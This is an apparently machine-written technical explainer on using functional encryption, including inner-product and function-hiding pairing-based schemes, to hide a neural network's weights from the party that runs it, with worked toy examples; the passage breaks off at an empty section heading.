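# Functional encryption for hiding part of a neural network from the party that runs it

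## What does it mean to hide part of a network from the party that runs it?

In functional encryption, a key made for a function f lets its holder learn f(x) from an encryption of x, but nothing else about x. In conventional encryption, the key lets its holder read the whole message, and anyone without it learns little more than the message's length. Cryptographers gave functional encryption a general definition in 2010 and 2011, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications and additions. Most of that work protects the data that goes into the network. In a less studied use, a company lets someone else run all or part of its network while hiding the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) from that party.

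The commercial setting already exists. In December 2026 customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, became able to run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). The customer supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and AWS manages the machines. Companies can install a model with downloadable weights themselves, but ordinarily not a proprietary one, as Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) explains. This is because anyone who read the weights out of the machine's memory could run a copy without the owner's permission. According to technical documentation from the chip maker NVIDIA, the result is a conflict between developers of the strongest models, who protect their weights by serving them from the cloud, and business customers, who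 want to process their data on machines they control. The security company Irregular, which published a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, adds that the theft of a model with dangerous capabilities carries safety risks well beyond lost revenue.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for developers, recommends encrypting weights when they are stored and when they are sent between machines. With ordinary encryption, however, a machine in someone else's building has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, because its processor multiplies plain numbers. NVIDIA's remedy is hardware that decrypts the weights only inside protected memory. The hope for functional encryption is that the machine could compute with the weights without ever holding them in readable form.

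### Who does what

Every such arrangement has four roles. The weight owner knows the hidden weights and wants to keep them from the evaluator. The key authority holds the master secret key and issues functional keys, each for one function. The input provider encrypts the data the network will run on. The evaluator runs the computation and sees its decrypted results.

One party may fill several of these roles, and what the encryption achieves depends on which ones it fills. The third column below uses an example from the survey *Functional Encryption* (Boneh, Sahai and Waters, 2012), in which a mail user gives a filtering service a key that reveals whether an encrypted email is spam and nothing more about it.

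| Role | Model on a hosting company's server | Spam filter | Model on the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight owner | model company | mail user, who has no need to hide the filter | model company |
| Key authority | model company | mail user | model company |
| Input provider | the model's users | sender of the email | customer |
| Evaluator | hosting company | filtering service | customer |

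In the last column, the customer encrypts its own data and then evaluates it, so encrypting the input hides it from nobody. Only the weights need hiding, and the customer they must be hidden from chooses every input. The key authority can always make itself a key for the function f(x) = x, which decrypts everything, so users of the hosted model have to trust the model company with any ciphertext that reaches it. Partly for this reason, some systems have a separate body issue the keys. In *Leveraging Functional Encryption and Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Traffic Forecasting* (2025), a key distribution centre gives one key to the party that encrypts and another to the party that decrypts.

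### A layer and where to cut

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through an activation function. *SoK*, a review of machine learning with functional encryption (Panzade and Takabi, 2022), uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as its example. ReLU is a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without activation functions, the layers would be equivalent to a single set of weighted sums.

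Take a toy layer with two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has the weights (2, 1), the second has (1, 3), and the input is (3, 2). The weighted sums are:

- 2·3 + 1·2 = 8
- 1·3 + 3·2 = 9

ReLU leaves both unchanged. Suppose the weight owner wants to hide the four weights. The evaluator computes the two sums through functional encryption and obtains 8 and 9 as ordinary numbers. It applies ReLU to them itself and runs the remaining layers, whose weights it can read. The hidden layer is the encrypted part of the network, and everything after it is the open part. The boundary values are the pair (8, 9), which passes from the encrypted part to the open part.

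Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues (2019), in *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption*, built an image classifier with a cut of this kind, though their aim was to hide the images. They explain that the cut is necessary because evaluating the function also decrypts the result, so the output is in plain numbers and a second encrypted block cannot take it as input. They judged functional encryption for arbitrary computations infeasible within a reasonable time, which ruled out treating the whole network as a single function with one key. They turned instead to practical schemes for two narrow families of functions. Inner-product functional encryption handles weighted sums, as in the toy layer. Quadratic functional encryption handles sums of products of two inputs, which is enough for a layer whose activation function is the square. With either scheme, the cut comes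 early in the network, and the weight owner gives up secrecy for every layer after it.

### The four algorithms

O'Neill (2010) and, independently, Boneh, Sahai and Waters, in *Functional Encryption* (2011), set out what a functional encryption scheme is and what it would mean for one to be secure. The name is slightly older; Waters had used it in a talk in 2008. A scheme consists of four algorithms:

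1. **Setup** takes a security parameter λ, which fixes how hard the scheme is to break, and produces public parameters pp and a master secret key mk.
2. **Key generation** takes mk and a function f, and produces a functional key sk_f.
3. **Encryption** takes pp and a message x, and produces a ciphertext c.
4. **Decryption** takes sk_f and c, and produces f(x).

The scheme is correct if decryption returns exactly f(x) for every function f and message x that the scheme supports. Ordinary public-key encryption is the special case where the only supported function is f(x) = x.

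For the toy layer, the key authority runs setup once and makes two functional keys, one for 2x₁ + x₂ and one for x₁ + 3x₂. The input provider encrypts (3, 2) and sends a single ciphertext. The evaluator decrypts it twice, getting 8 with the first key and 9 with the second. It needs no further help from anyone, and the same two keys work on every later ciphertext.

### The security game

Informally, someone who holds keys for several functions should learn the values of those functions on x and nothing more, even by combining the keys. The basic formal version is a game between an attacker and a challenger:

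1. The challenger runs setup and gives the attacker the public parameters.
2. The attacker asks for functional keys for functions of its choice, and receives them.
3. The attacker names two messages, m₀ and m₁. Every function for which it has a key must give the same value on both.
4. The challenger encrypts one of the two messages, without revealing which, and hands over the ciphertext.
5. The attacker may ask for more keys under the same restriction, and then guesses which message it was.

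The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can tell whether the ciphertext holds m₀ or m₁ noticeably better than by random guessing. More exactly, the probability that the attacker answers "m₁" must be nearly the same in both cases. The difference must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ as λ grows.

Without the restriction in the third step, the attacker could decrypt the ciphertext and compare the result with what each message would give. An attacker with only the key for the weights (2, 1) may name (3, 2) and (4, 0), since both give 8, and a secure scheme must leave it unable to tell them apart. With both toy keys, it cannot name any two different messages. The equations 2x₁ + x₂ = 8 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 9 have one solution, (3, 2), so an evaluator who knows the weights can work out the input even if the encryption has no flaw. Functional encryption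 hides only what the values f(x) do not reveal about x, so part of a layer's input stays hidden only if the layer computes fewer independent sums than it has inputs.

Boneh and colleagues also showed that the game is too weak for some functions, such as one-way permutations, which are easy to compute but hard to undo and never give two messages the same value. Consider a bad scheme whose key reveals x itself, leaving the holder to compute f(x). An attacker with that key can only name two identical messages, so it can never win, and the scheme counts as secure. Boneh and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition based on simulation. It requires that another algorithm can work out, from the function values alone, anything an attacker can work out from the ciphertext and its keys. The full-strength version is unattainable without a random oracle, an idealised hash function.

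The weakness probably matters little for the first layer of a network. Barbosa and Farshim, in *On the Semantic Security of Functional Encryption Schemes*, summarise O'Neill's result that the game is as good as his stricter definition if the attacker collects its keys before it sees the ciphertext, and if anyone given some function values can efficiently find a message that produces them. For weighted sums modulo a prime, such a message can be found by solving linear equations.

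### The difference from homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption also allows computation on ciphertexts, but it leaves the result encrypted. Given an encryption of (3, 2), an evaluator could compute encryptions of 8 and 9, but would have to send them to the holder of the secret key to be read. In the survey by Boneh and colleagues, a spam filter that uses homomorphic encryption can attach an encrypted label to an email but cannot block the email, because it cannot read the label. With a functional key, the filter can read the label and block the email. However, a functional key also shows the evaluator real outputs of the hidden layer, each of which carries some information about the weights. Homomorphic encryption also lets one layer's encrypted output serve as the next layer's input, so the designer does not have to divide the network into an encrypted part and an open part.

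### How the evaluator may behave

A semi-honest evaluator follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it sees. In the toy case, it decrypts the ciphertexts it receives, passes the correct boundary values to the open part, and records every pair for later study. A malicious evaluator may do anything, including returning false answers, using its keys on ciphertexts not meant for it, or feeding in inputs designed to expose the weights.

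Work on encrypted inference usually assumes semi-honest parties. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for building networks under homomorphic encryption, assumes that both client and server follow the protocol. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference on several graphics processors, does the same. It excludes servers that return wrong results from its threat model because encryption keeps data confidential but does not guarantee correct computation. This assumption is reasonable for a cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but less so for a party suspected of wanting to copy the model. When the customer both provides the inputs and evaluates the network, semi-honest and malicious behaviour also become harder to distinguish, because the customer is entitled to choose the inputs and could use well-chosen ones in an attack without breaking the protocol.

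### Input, weights and architecture

"Encrypted neural network" can mean that the input, the weights or the architecture is secret. The input is the data on which someone runs the network, the weights are the numbers inside it, and the architecture is the number of layers, their widths and the operations they perform. In the toy case, an evaluator with two functional keys, each for a list of two numbers, knows that the layer has two neurons and two inputs, even if the scheme hides the four weights completely. *Cerium* treats the architecture as public and does not protect anything the pattern of computation reveals, such as the size of the input and the number of words or word fragments that a model generates.

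Most published systems hide only the input. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), the server holds the weights unencrypted, which the paper describes as the assumption behind most earlier encrypted networks. Both it and *FHEON* mention that the weights could be encrypted too, but neither attempts it. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), which runs networks of logic gates on encrypted inputs, explicitly sets aside model confidentiality and lets the server know every function the network has learned. All of these systems use homomorphic encryption. Hiding only the input makes sense for a service provider that runs its own model, but it doesn't help a weight owner whose model runs on someone else's server.

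The definition of functional encryption also doesn't help such an owner. The game above tests what an attacker can learn about x, and the attacker picks the functions, so it knows them all. Hiding f requires an additional property called function hiding. For weighted sums, *A survey on Functional Encryption* (2021) defines this property as keys and ciphertexts that reveal nothing about the two lists of numbers beyond their weighted sum.

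## Does ordinary functional encryption hide the model or only the data?

Ordinary functional encryption hides only the data. In the standard schemes for weighted sums, the evaluator needs the weights to decrypt, so the key authority provides them with the functional key. Bishop, Jain and Kowalczyk note in *Function-Hiding Inner Product Encryption* (2015) that the secret keys in the simplest such scheme "include vectors given in the clear". The quadratic scheme of Ryffel and colleagues also reveals the function, because its functional key consists of one group element and a readable list of the function's coefficients.

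### The inner-product scheme

In *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products* (2015), Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues limited their scheme to weighted sums to make it practical. In one of their examples, a teacher holds a functional key for the weights of the tests, quizzes and project, and learns a pupil's final grade from the encrypted marks without seeing the marks. There is no reason to hide the weights from the teacher, who chose them.

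The scheme works in a group, which here means a set with a multiplication rule in which every element is a power of one fixed element g. Computing g^a from a is quick. Going back from g^a to a is the discrete logarithm problem, and in a well-chosen group nobody knows how to solve it in reasonable time when a is large. The group has p elements, where p is a large prime, so exponents count modulo p. For an input x and a row of weights w, each a list of n numbers, the four algorithms are:

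1. **Setup.** The key authority picks random numbers s₁, …, sₙ as the master secret key, and publishes hᵢ = g^(sᵢ) for each of them.
2. **Encryption.** The input provider picks a fresh random number r. It computes c₀ = g^r and, for each input, cᵢ = hᵢ^r · g^(xᵢ).
3. **Key generation.** The key authority computes the functional key k = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ.
4. **Decryption.** The evaluator computes (c₁^(w₁) · … · cₙ^(wₙ)) / c₀^k. The result is g raised to the weighted sum, and the evaluator searches for the exponent.

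Here is the first toy neuron, with weights (2, 1) and input (3, 2). The ciphertext row gives only the exponents of the values the evaluator receives, which are g⁴, g²³ and g³⁰.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master secret key | key authority | random choice | (5, 7) |
| Functional key | key authority | 2·5 + 1·7 | 17 |
| Randomness | input provider | random choice | 4 |
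| Ciphertext | input provider | 4, then 5·4 + 3, then 7·4 + 2 | 4, 23, 30 |
| Decryption | evaluator | 2·23 + 1·30 − 4·17 | 8 |

The input provider never learns 5 or 7. It raises the published g⁵ and g⁷ to the power 4, which adds a mask of 20 to the first input and 28 to the second. Weighted by (2, 1), the masks add up to 68. The functional key, 17, lets the evaluator remove this total, since 4·17 = 68, but not either mask separately.

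The evaluator ends up with g⁸ and has to find the exponent, 8. This search, called a bounded discrete logarithm, works only because the answer is small, so the designer must keep the weighted sums within a modest range. Abdalla and colleagues also give a version that avoids the search, based on learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors.

The security proof rests on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption that nobody given g^a and g^b can efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random group element. For an attacker who holds the key for (2, 1) and tries to tell (3, 2) from (4, 0), the proof replaces the ciphertext with an encryption of a random point on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 8. The key still returns 8, but the ciphertext no longer depends on which message the challenger chose. An attacker who noticed the replacement could break the assumption. The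 proof covers only attackers who choose their two messages before they see the public key, a weaker guarantee known as selective security.

This encryption hides the data, (3, 2), but not the weights, which the evaluator needs for decryption. The weights are exponents in the decryption formula. The first weight is 2 and the second is 1, so the evaluator raises g²³ to the power 2 and g³⁰ to the power 1. An evaluator who held only the number 17 would not know how to combine g²³ and g³⁰. In the pseudocode of *Poster*, a short conference paper on a privacy-preserving neural network, the decryption routine takes the ciphertext, the functional key and the row of weights as separate arguments.

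Withholding the weights would therefore disable the evaluator without keeping them secret. The public key contains g⁵ and g⁷, so anyone who has the number 17 can test the guess (2, 1) by checking whether (g⁵)² · g⁷ equals g¹⁷. With two small weights, they can try every combination in a moment.

### Swapping the weights and the input

Swapping the weights and the inputs in a weighted sum does not change the result. The weight owner can therefore encrypt the weights as if they were data, and the key authority can issue a functional key for each input. This needs no new cryptography, because the scheme protects the weights as it would any other encrypted message.

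In the toy layer, encrypting the row (2, 1) with the same master key (5, 7) and randomness 6 gives a ciphertext with exponents 6, 32 and 43. The functional key for the input (3, 2) is 3·5 + 2·7 = 29. The evaluator computes 3·32 + 2·43 − 6·29 = 8. The second row, (1, 3), encrypted with randomness 3, has exponents 3, 16 and 24, and the same functional key gives 3·16 + 2·24 − 3·29 = 9. Each input needs only one key for the whole layer, regardless of the number of neurons.

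*Function-Private Functional Encryption in the Private-Key Setting* (Brakerski and Segev, 2015) describes the swap for general functions, not only weighted sums. The description of f becomes the message, and the message x becomes the function that takes a description of f and returns f(x). If a scheme encrypts only messages of limited length, it then supports only functions with short descriptions, so a large network may not fit.

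In the original arrangement, the key authority issues its keys once and can then go offline. After the swap, it must compute a new key for each input, and it must see the input to do so. The evaluator must also know the input, because the input now supplies the exponents. A hosting company would therefore read its users' data, which functional encryption normally prevents.

A customer who runs the model on its own machines doesn't need its own data hidden from it, but it has to send every input to the key authority. If the model company is the authority, it receives the customer's data. The company also knows the weights, so it could skip the encryption and send back 8 and 9. The swap is useful only if the two sides can agree on a separate authority that the customer trusts with its inputs and the company trusts with a master key that decrypts the weights.

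Functional keys can also be combined to reveal more than each does alone. Suppose the customer asks for a key for (3, 2), which is 29, and then for (1, 1), which is 12. The customer can solve these two equations for the master secret key, (5, 7), and use it to decrypt every row in the layer. Under any scheme for weighted sums, enough keys determine the encrypted list, as the two toy keys did for the input. Abdalla and colleagues compare an attacker with that many keys to one who holds the master secret key, and in their own scheme the attacker can actually compute that key. The authority can at least count the keys it issues and stop before there are enough to do this.

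### What function hiding promises

Function hiding keeps the same roles but conceals the function in the functional key. *Predicate Privacy in Encryption Systems* (Shen, Shi and Waters, 2009) introduced the idea for keys that test whether encrypted data meets some condition. Brakerski and Segev give the example of someone who keeps encrypted files with a storage service and searches them by sending the service a functional key for each query. Without function hiding, the service may learn what the person is looking for. A weight owner faces the same risk with a key that contains a row of weights.

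The formal definition is a game like the one for ordinary functional encryption, except that the attacker now has to guess about functions as well as messages:

1. The challenger runs setup, keeps the master secret key, and secretly picks a bit b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The attacker submits pairs of functions (f₀, f₁). For each pair, the challenger returns a functional key for f_b.
3. The attacker submits pairs of messages (x₀, x₁). For each pair, the challenger returns an encryption of x_b, with the same b throughout.
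4. The attacker may make both kinds of request in any order and as often as it can afford, and then guesses b.

As in the ordinary game, decryption alone must not reveal the answer, so f₀(x₀) must equal f₁(x₁) for every pair of functions and every pair of messages. The two messages in a pair must have the same length, and so must the descriptions of the two functions. A scheme is function-hiding if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than random guessing.

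In the toy case, the attacker may submit the weight rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) together with the inputs (3, 2) and (5, 1). The first row applied to the first input gives 8, and so does the second row applied to the second input. A function-hiding scheme must prevent the attacker from telling which row is in the key and which input is in the ciphertext.

Bishop and colleagues proved their scheme secure under a narrower rule, in which all four combinations of the two rows and the two inputs must give the same value. That rule excludes the example, because (2, 1) applied to (5, 1) gives 11. Kim, Lewi and colleagues, in *Function-Hiding Inner Product Encryption is Practical* (2018), call the restriction somewhat unrealistic and note that Lin and Vaikuntanathan found a general way to remove it, which doubles the length of keys and ciphertexts. *Functional Encryption for Inner Product with Full Function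 Privacy* (2016) presents a scheme that doesn't need the restriction in the first place.

The two rules are equivalent for a customer who supplies its own inputs. The customer knows the input in every ciphertext, so x₀ and x₁ are equal, and both rules require only that the two rows of weights give the same result on that input. The narrower guarantee is therefore enough to protect the weights from this customer. The difference matters when the evaluator is a hosting company that should learn neither the weights nor the input.

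Under either rule, the guarantee covers the functional key but not the answers. The rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) give the same answer on every multiple of (2, 1), such as (4, 2), so a customer who used only those inputs could not tell the rows apart. On (3, 2), however, the first row gives 8 and the second gives 9. The game forbids that request, but a real customer can make it. How many such requests it takes to expose a whole layer is a separate question from how well the key is encrypted.

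### Why the encryption key has to stay secret

With public-key encryption, anyone can make ciphertexts. An evaluator holding an unreadable functional key for (2, 1) could therefore encrypt (1, 0), decrypt it with that key, and get 2. It could then do the same with (0, 1) and get 1. Because one such test for each position reveals the whole row, Bishop and colleagues conclude that function hiding for weighted sums is impossible in a public-key scheme. *Simulation Secure Multi-Input Quadratic Functional Encryption* (Alborch Escobar, Canard and Laguillaumie, 2024) also lists function hiding as a property of secret-key schemes only.

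The game leads to the same conclusion. An attacker who can encrypt any x can compare f₀(x) with f₁(x), so it could fairly submit only pairs of functions that agree on every input. The scheme could then hide only how a function is written. This is the goal of program obfuscation, which turns a program into an unintelligible one that behaves identically. Bishop and colleagues note that function hiding with public-key encryption would imply obfuscation, whereas no such implication is known for secret-key encryption.

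There are exceptions, but they do not help with a layer of weights. *Function-Private Identity-Based Encryption* (Boneh, Raghunathan and Segev, 2013) studies keys that each decrypt messages addressed to one identity. The holder of a key can test whether it fits a given identity, but if the identity is unpredictable enough, there are too many candidates to try. Unpredictability does not protect a row of weights in this way, because each test reveals a weight directly instead of giving a yes or no.

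*Making Public Key Functional Encryption Function Private, Distributively* (2018) takes another approach, splitting the functional key into shares. Each share gives only part of the result, and the parts are added to get f(x). This brings function privacy to public-key schemes, but it requires at least two parties who do not pool their shares, so it does not work for a customer running a model alone on its own machines.

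Secret-key encryption stops the evaluator from testing its key, but it also limits who can encrypt the inputs. Encryption now requires the master secret key, whose holder can encrypt any test input it likes. A customer who must not learn the weights therefore cannot be given that key, and so cannot encrypt its own data. Someone else has to encrypt each input and will see it in the process. Function hiding thus has the same difficulty as the swap, because a party outside the customer's building has to take part in every query. If that party is the model company, it could again compute the layer itself.

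Function hiding suits the hosting company better, because the host can't read the weights or the users' data. Users must hold the secret encryption key or send their data through someone who does, and any user who gives the host the key lets it read out the weights. Function hiding is therefore safest when the inputs come from a few sources that belong to the weight owner, such as a company's own sensors or branch offices.

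### A general way to add function hiding

Brakerski and Segev showed how to turn a secret-key scheme that protects only messages into one that also hides functions. The natural first attempt is to encrypt the function with ordinary symmetric encryption, which uses one key k to both encrypt and decrypt. The key authority encrypts the description of f under k to get a ciphertext c. It then issues a functional key for a new function that takes a message x and a key k, decrypts c with k to recover f, and returns f(x). The input provider encrypts the pair (x, k) instead of x alone. The evaluator still obtains f(x), but its functional key contains the description of f only in encrypted form.

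This version works, but Brakerski and Segev could not prove it secure in the full game. Proving that c hides f requires that k appear nowhere else, but every ciphertext must contain k for decryption to work. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier used the same construction for a weaker goal, in which the attacker must commit to a single function before seeing any ciphertexts.

The solution is to encrypt the function twice, under independent keys k and k′. The functional key contains both encrypted copies, c and c′. The ciphertext has four slots, for two messages and two keys. In normal use it holds x and k, and the other two slots are empty. Decryption opens the first copy if the ciphertext contains k, and the second copy if it contains only k′. The second copy and the empty slots are not needed in normal use, but they let the proof replace one function with another while decryption keeps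 working. The table follows the proof for the weights (2, 1) and (1, 3) and the inputs (3, 2) and (5, 1).

| Stage | First copy | Second copy | Ciphertext holds | Why the attacker cannot notice the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) and k | starting point: the real scheme with b = 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 2) and k | k′ is not in use, so the second copy is unreadable |
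| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (5, 1) and k′ | decryption still gives 8 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (5, 1) and k′ | k is not in use, so the first copy is unreadable |
| 4 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (5, 1) and k | decryption still gives 8; this is the real scheme with b = 1 |

The changes in stages 1 and 3 are undetectable if the symmetric encryption is secure, and those in stages 2 and 4 are undetectable if the original scheme protects messages. An attacker who can tell stage 0 from stage 4 must notice at least one of the four changes, and so must break either the symmetric encryption or the original scheme's message protection. The attacker's advantage is at most twice the sum of the best advantages against these two.

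The main condition is that the original scheme must support a rich class of functions. Its functional keys must be able to decrypt a symmetrically encrypted function and then run it. Brakerski and Segev assume a scheme that handles every circuit up to some size. The circuit for the new function contains two copies of the circuit for f and two of the decryption circuit. The inner-product scheme of Abdalla and colleagues cannot be the starting point, because symmetric decryption is not a weighted sum. Brakerski and Segev left open the problem of building function hiding in this way from such restricted schemes.

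The new scheme also has the limits of the starting scheme. If the starting scheme is secure only against attackers who choose their messages in advance or hold a limited number of keys, so is the new one. Starting schemes that tolerate any number of keys rest on strong assumptions, such as the existence of secure obfuscation. Others rest on weaker assumptions. One needs only a one-way function, the most basic ingredient of cryptography, but its designer must fix the number of functional keys and the size of the functions beforehand, and its ciphertexts grow in proportion to both.

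A weight owner might be able to accept a limit on the number of keys, because the starting scheme handles arbitrary circuits. The function f could be an entire network, including its activation functions, so one functional key would cover every layer and leave no open part. However, Bishop and colleagues described this general route as extremely inefficient in 2015, even for weighted sums, and in 2018 Kim and colleagues still judged general-purpose functional encryption far too inefficient for practical use.

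In *It Runs and it Hides*, Bakas and Michalas (2023) propose a more efficient conversion. It also starts from any scheme that protects messages, but it relies on a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware like NVIDIA's. They report that it needs little storage and computation. However, a weight owner who trusts such hardware could simply decrypt the weights inside it.

Bishop and colleagues built function hiding for weighted sums alone, using pairings directly instead of general-purpose methods. Pairings are maps on elliptic-curve groups that multiply two hidden exponents. Kim and colleagues shortened the keys and ciphertexts, and *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* (2025) uses their scheme because it hides both lists of numbers from the party that decrypts.

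## How can a layer be computed when its weights are encrypted?

In the scheme of Abdalla and colleagues, the evaluator multiplies an input x it cannot read by a weight it can read. It raises the group element g^x to the power of the weight, so a weight of 2 gives g^(2x). If the weight is also hidden, in an element g^w, the evaluator doesn't know what power to use. Multiplying the two elements gives g^(w+x), which contains the sum instead of the product, and under the Diffie-Hellman assumption nobody can efficiently compute g^(wx) from g^w and g^x. A pairing lets the evaluator multiply the two hidden exponents.

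### Pairings

A pairing e connects three groups, G₁, G₂ and G_T, which all have the same prime number of elements, q. It takes one element from G₁ and one from G₂ and returns an element of G_T, the target group. If g₁ and g₂ generate the first two groups and g_T stands for e(g₁, g₂), then for all numbers a and b:

e(g₁^a, g₂^b) = g_T^(ab)

The evaluator can therefore multiply two exponents without reading either. Multiplying elements of G_T then adds their exponents. For the first toy neuron, e(g₁², g₂³) · e(g₁¹, g₂²) = g_T^(6+2) = g_T⁸, where the exponent 8 is the weighted sum.

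This works only once because the result lies in G_T, and e accepts only elements of G₁ and G₂. The evaluator therefore cannot multiply the result by a third hidden number. It also cannot multiply two exponents from the same group, such as two weights. One multiplication is enough for a weighted sum, in which every term is one weight times one input, but not for a second layer of hidden weights. Cryptographers have proposed multilinear maps, which would multiply more than two hidden exponents, but Kim and colleagues cite numerous attacks that cast doubt on schemes built from them.

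In practice, G₁ and G₂ consist of points on an elliptic curve, and G_T consists of elements of a finite field. *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* uses the curve BLS12-381, for which q is a 255-bit number.

### The scheme of Kim and colleagues

An evaluator who knows g₁ and is given g₁² and g₁¹ can find the weights (2, 1) by trying small exponents. Kim and colleagues therefore disguise the weights with a secret matrix B and the input with a companion matrix B*. The two disguises cancel when the evaluator combines a whole functional key with a whole ciphertext.

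For a row of n weights w and an input x of n numbers, the scheme works as follows, with all exponents modulo q:

1. **Setup.** The key authority picks generators g₁ and g₂ and a random n × n matrix B that has an inverse. It computes B* = det(B)·(B⁻¹)ᵀ. Here det(B) is the determinant, a single number calculated from the matrix, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The master secret key consists of g₁, g₂, B and B*. The public parameters describe the groups, the pairing and the set S of permitted answers.
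2. **Key generation.** The key authority picks a random number α. The functional key is K₁ = g₁^(α·det(B)) and K₂ = g₁^(α·wB), where K₂ is a list of n group elements, one for each number in the list wB.
3. **Encryption.** The input provider picks a random number β. The ciphertext is C₁ = g₂^β and C₂ = g₂^(β·xB*), where C₂ is also a list of n elements.
4. **Decryption.** The evaluator computes D₁ = e(K₁, C₁). It then pairs each element of K₂ with the matching element of C₂ and multiplies the results to get D₂. The answer is the number z in S for which D₁^z = D₂.

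Decryption works because of how B* is defined. Its transpose, (B*)ᵀ, is det(B)·B⁻¹, so B·(B*)ᵀ is det(B) times the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The exponent in D₂ is therefore:

αβ · wB · (xB*)ᵀ = αβ · w · B(B*)ᵀ · xᵀ = αβ · det(B) · (w·x)

D₁ has the exponent αβ·det(B). The two exponents share the same unknown factor, and their ratio is the weighted sum w·x.

For the first toy neuron, let B have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its determinant is 1, and B* has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Let α be 3 and β be 5.

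| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise the weights | key authority | (2, 1)·B | (3, 4) |
| Functional key | key authority | 3·1, then 3·(3, 4) | 3, then (9, 12) |
| Disguise the input | input provider | (3, 2)·B* | (4, −1) |
| Ciphertext | input provider | 5, then 5·(4, −1) | 5, then (20, −5) |
| D₁ | evaluator | 3·5 | 15 |
| D₂ | evaluator | 9·20 + 12·(−5) | 120 |
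| Answer | evaluator | search for z with 15·z = 120 | 8 |

### Why the evaluator cannot undo B

The evaluator receives three group elements in the functional key and three in the ciphertext. It computes two more, D₁ and D₂, and learns the number 8. It never sees the exponents in the table. The exponents in this toy example are small enough to find by search, but in the real scheme they are spread over all the numbers below q, so finding one requires solving a full discrete logarithm problem.

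Even someone who knew the exponents in the functional key could not identify the weights from them. Dividing 9 and 12 by 3 gives (3, 4), but every non-zero row of weights gives (3, 4) when multiplied by some matrix B. For instance, the row (1, 3) gives (3, 4) if B has the rows (6, 7) and (−1, −1), and this B also has determinant 1.

The random α makes two keys for the same row look unrelated, and β does the same for two encryptions of the same input.

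An input provider, by contrast, must hold B*, and can calculate B from it up to a constant factor. With the inverse of B, whose rows here are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), the provider could undo B's effect on a functional key without knowing the key's exponents. It would square g₁⁹ and divide by g₁¹² to get g₁⁶, then divide g₁¹² by g₁⁹ to get g₁³. Comparing both results with K₁ = g₁³ gives the weights 2 and 1. Withholding B from a provider that has B* would therefore not protect the weights.

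### Recovering the answer

The evaluator now has D₁ and D₂ and must find the number z for which D₁^z = D₂. Trying every possible z works but is slow. Kim and colleagues' code uses the baby-step giant-step method, which takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible values of z.

Suppose the toy weights and inputs all lie between 0 and 3. The largest possible sum is 2·3·3 = 18, so there are 19 possible answers. The square root of 19, rounded up, is 5.

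1. **Baby steps.** The evaluator computes D₁⁰, D₁¹, D₁², D₁³ and D₁⁴ and stores them in a table. Their exponents are 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60.
2. **Giant steps.** The evaluator looks for D₂, with exponent 120, in the table and does not find it. It divides D₂ by D₁⁵, which lowers the exponent by 75 to 45, and looks again. This time it finds a match with D₁³.
3. **Answer.** One giant step of 5 plus 3 baby steps makes 8.

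The weights and inputs have to be small integers because the table grows quickly with their size. If the inputs are at most X in size and the weights at most W, a sum of n products is at most n·W·X. Adding one bit to both the weights and the inputs roughly quadruples the range of answers and doubles the size of the table. Consider a neuron with 784 non-negative inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and weights of either sign. A table that covers every possible answer has about 7,100 entries with 8-bit numbers, about 1.8 million with 16-bit numbers, and about 120 billion with 32-bit numbers.

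Actual sums are usually far below the maximum, so a designer can search a narrower range. But an unusual input may produce a sum outside that range, and decryption then returns an error instead of a number.

The table also has to be rebuilt for every neuron and every input, because the base of the search, D₁, depends on both α and β. In the scheme of Abdalla and colleagues, the base is always g, so one table works for every decryption.

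### Turning real weights into integers

Trained weights are usually fractions, so the designer multiplies them by a scale factor and rounds to get integers, then does the same to the inputs. Suppose the weights are 0.52 and 0.23, the inputs are 0.75 and 0.5, and both scale factors are 4. The weights become 2.08 and 0.92, which round to (2, 1), and the inputs become exactly (3, 2). Decryption returns 8, and the evaluator divides by 4·4 = 16 to get 0.5. The true sum is 0.505, so rounding caused an error of 0.005.

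Exponents are taken modulo q, so a negative number −a becomes q − a. If the search covers both signs, the evaluator subtracts q from any answer above q/2 to get the negative number it represents. The evaluator cannot confuse positive and negative sums as long as the range of sums is far smaller than q.

*Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* applies the scheme to single neurons that classify heart and brain signals as normal or abnormal. The heart readings are unsigned 6-bit integers, and the brain readings are signed 12-bit integers. Both classifiers use a table of 16,384 entries, enough to search about 268 million possible answers.

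Most neurons also add a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum. In those classifiers, the evaluator knows the bias and uses it as the threshold between normal and abnormal. A weight owner who wants to hide the bias can append it to the row of weights and append a 1 to every input. The bias must be multiplied by both scale factors, because the appended 1 is not scaled. In the toy example, a bias of 0.25 becomes 0.25·16 = 4, and the sum becomes 2·3 + 1·2 + 4·1 = 12, or 0.75 after division by 16.

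### Computing a whole layer

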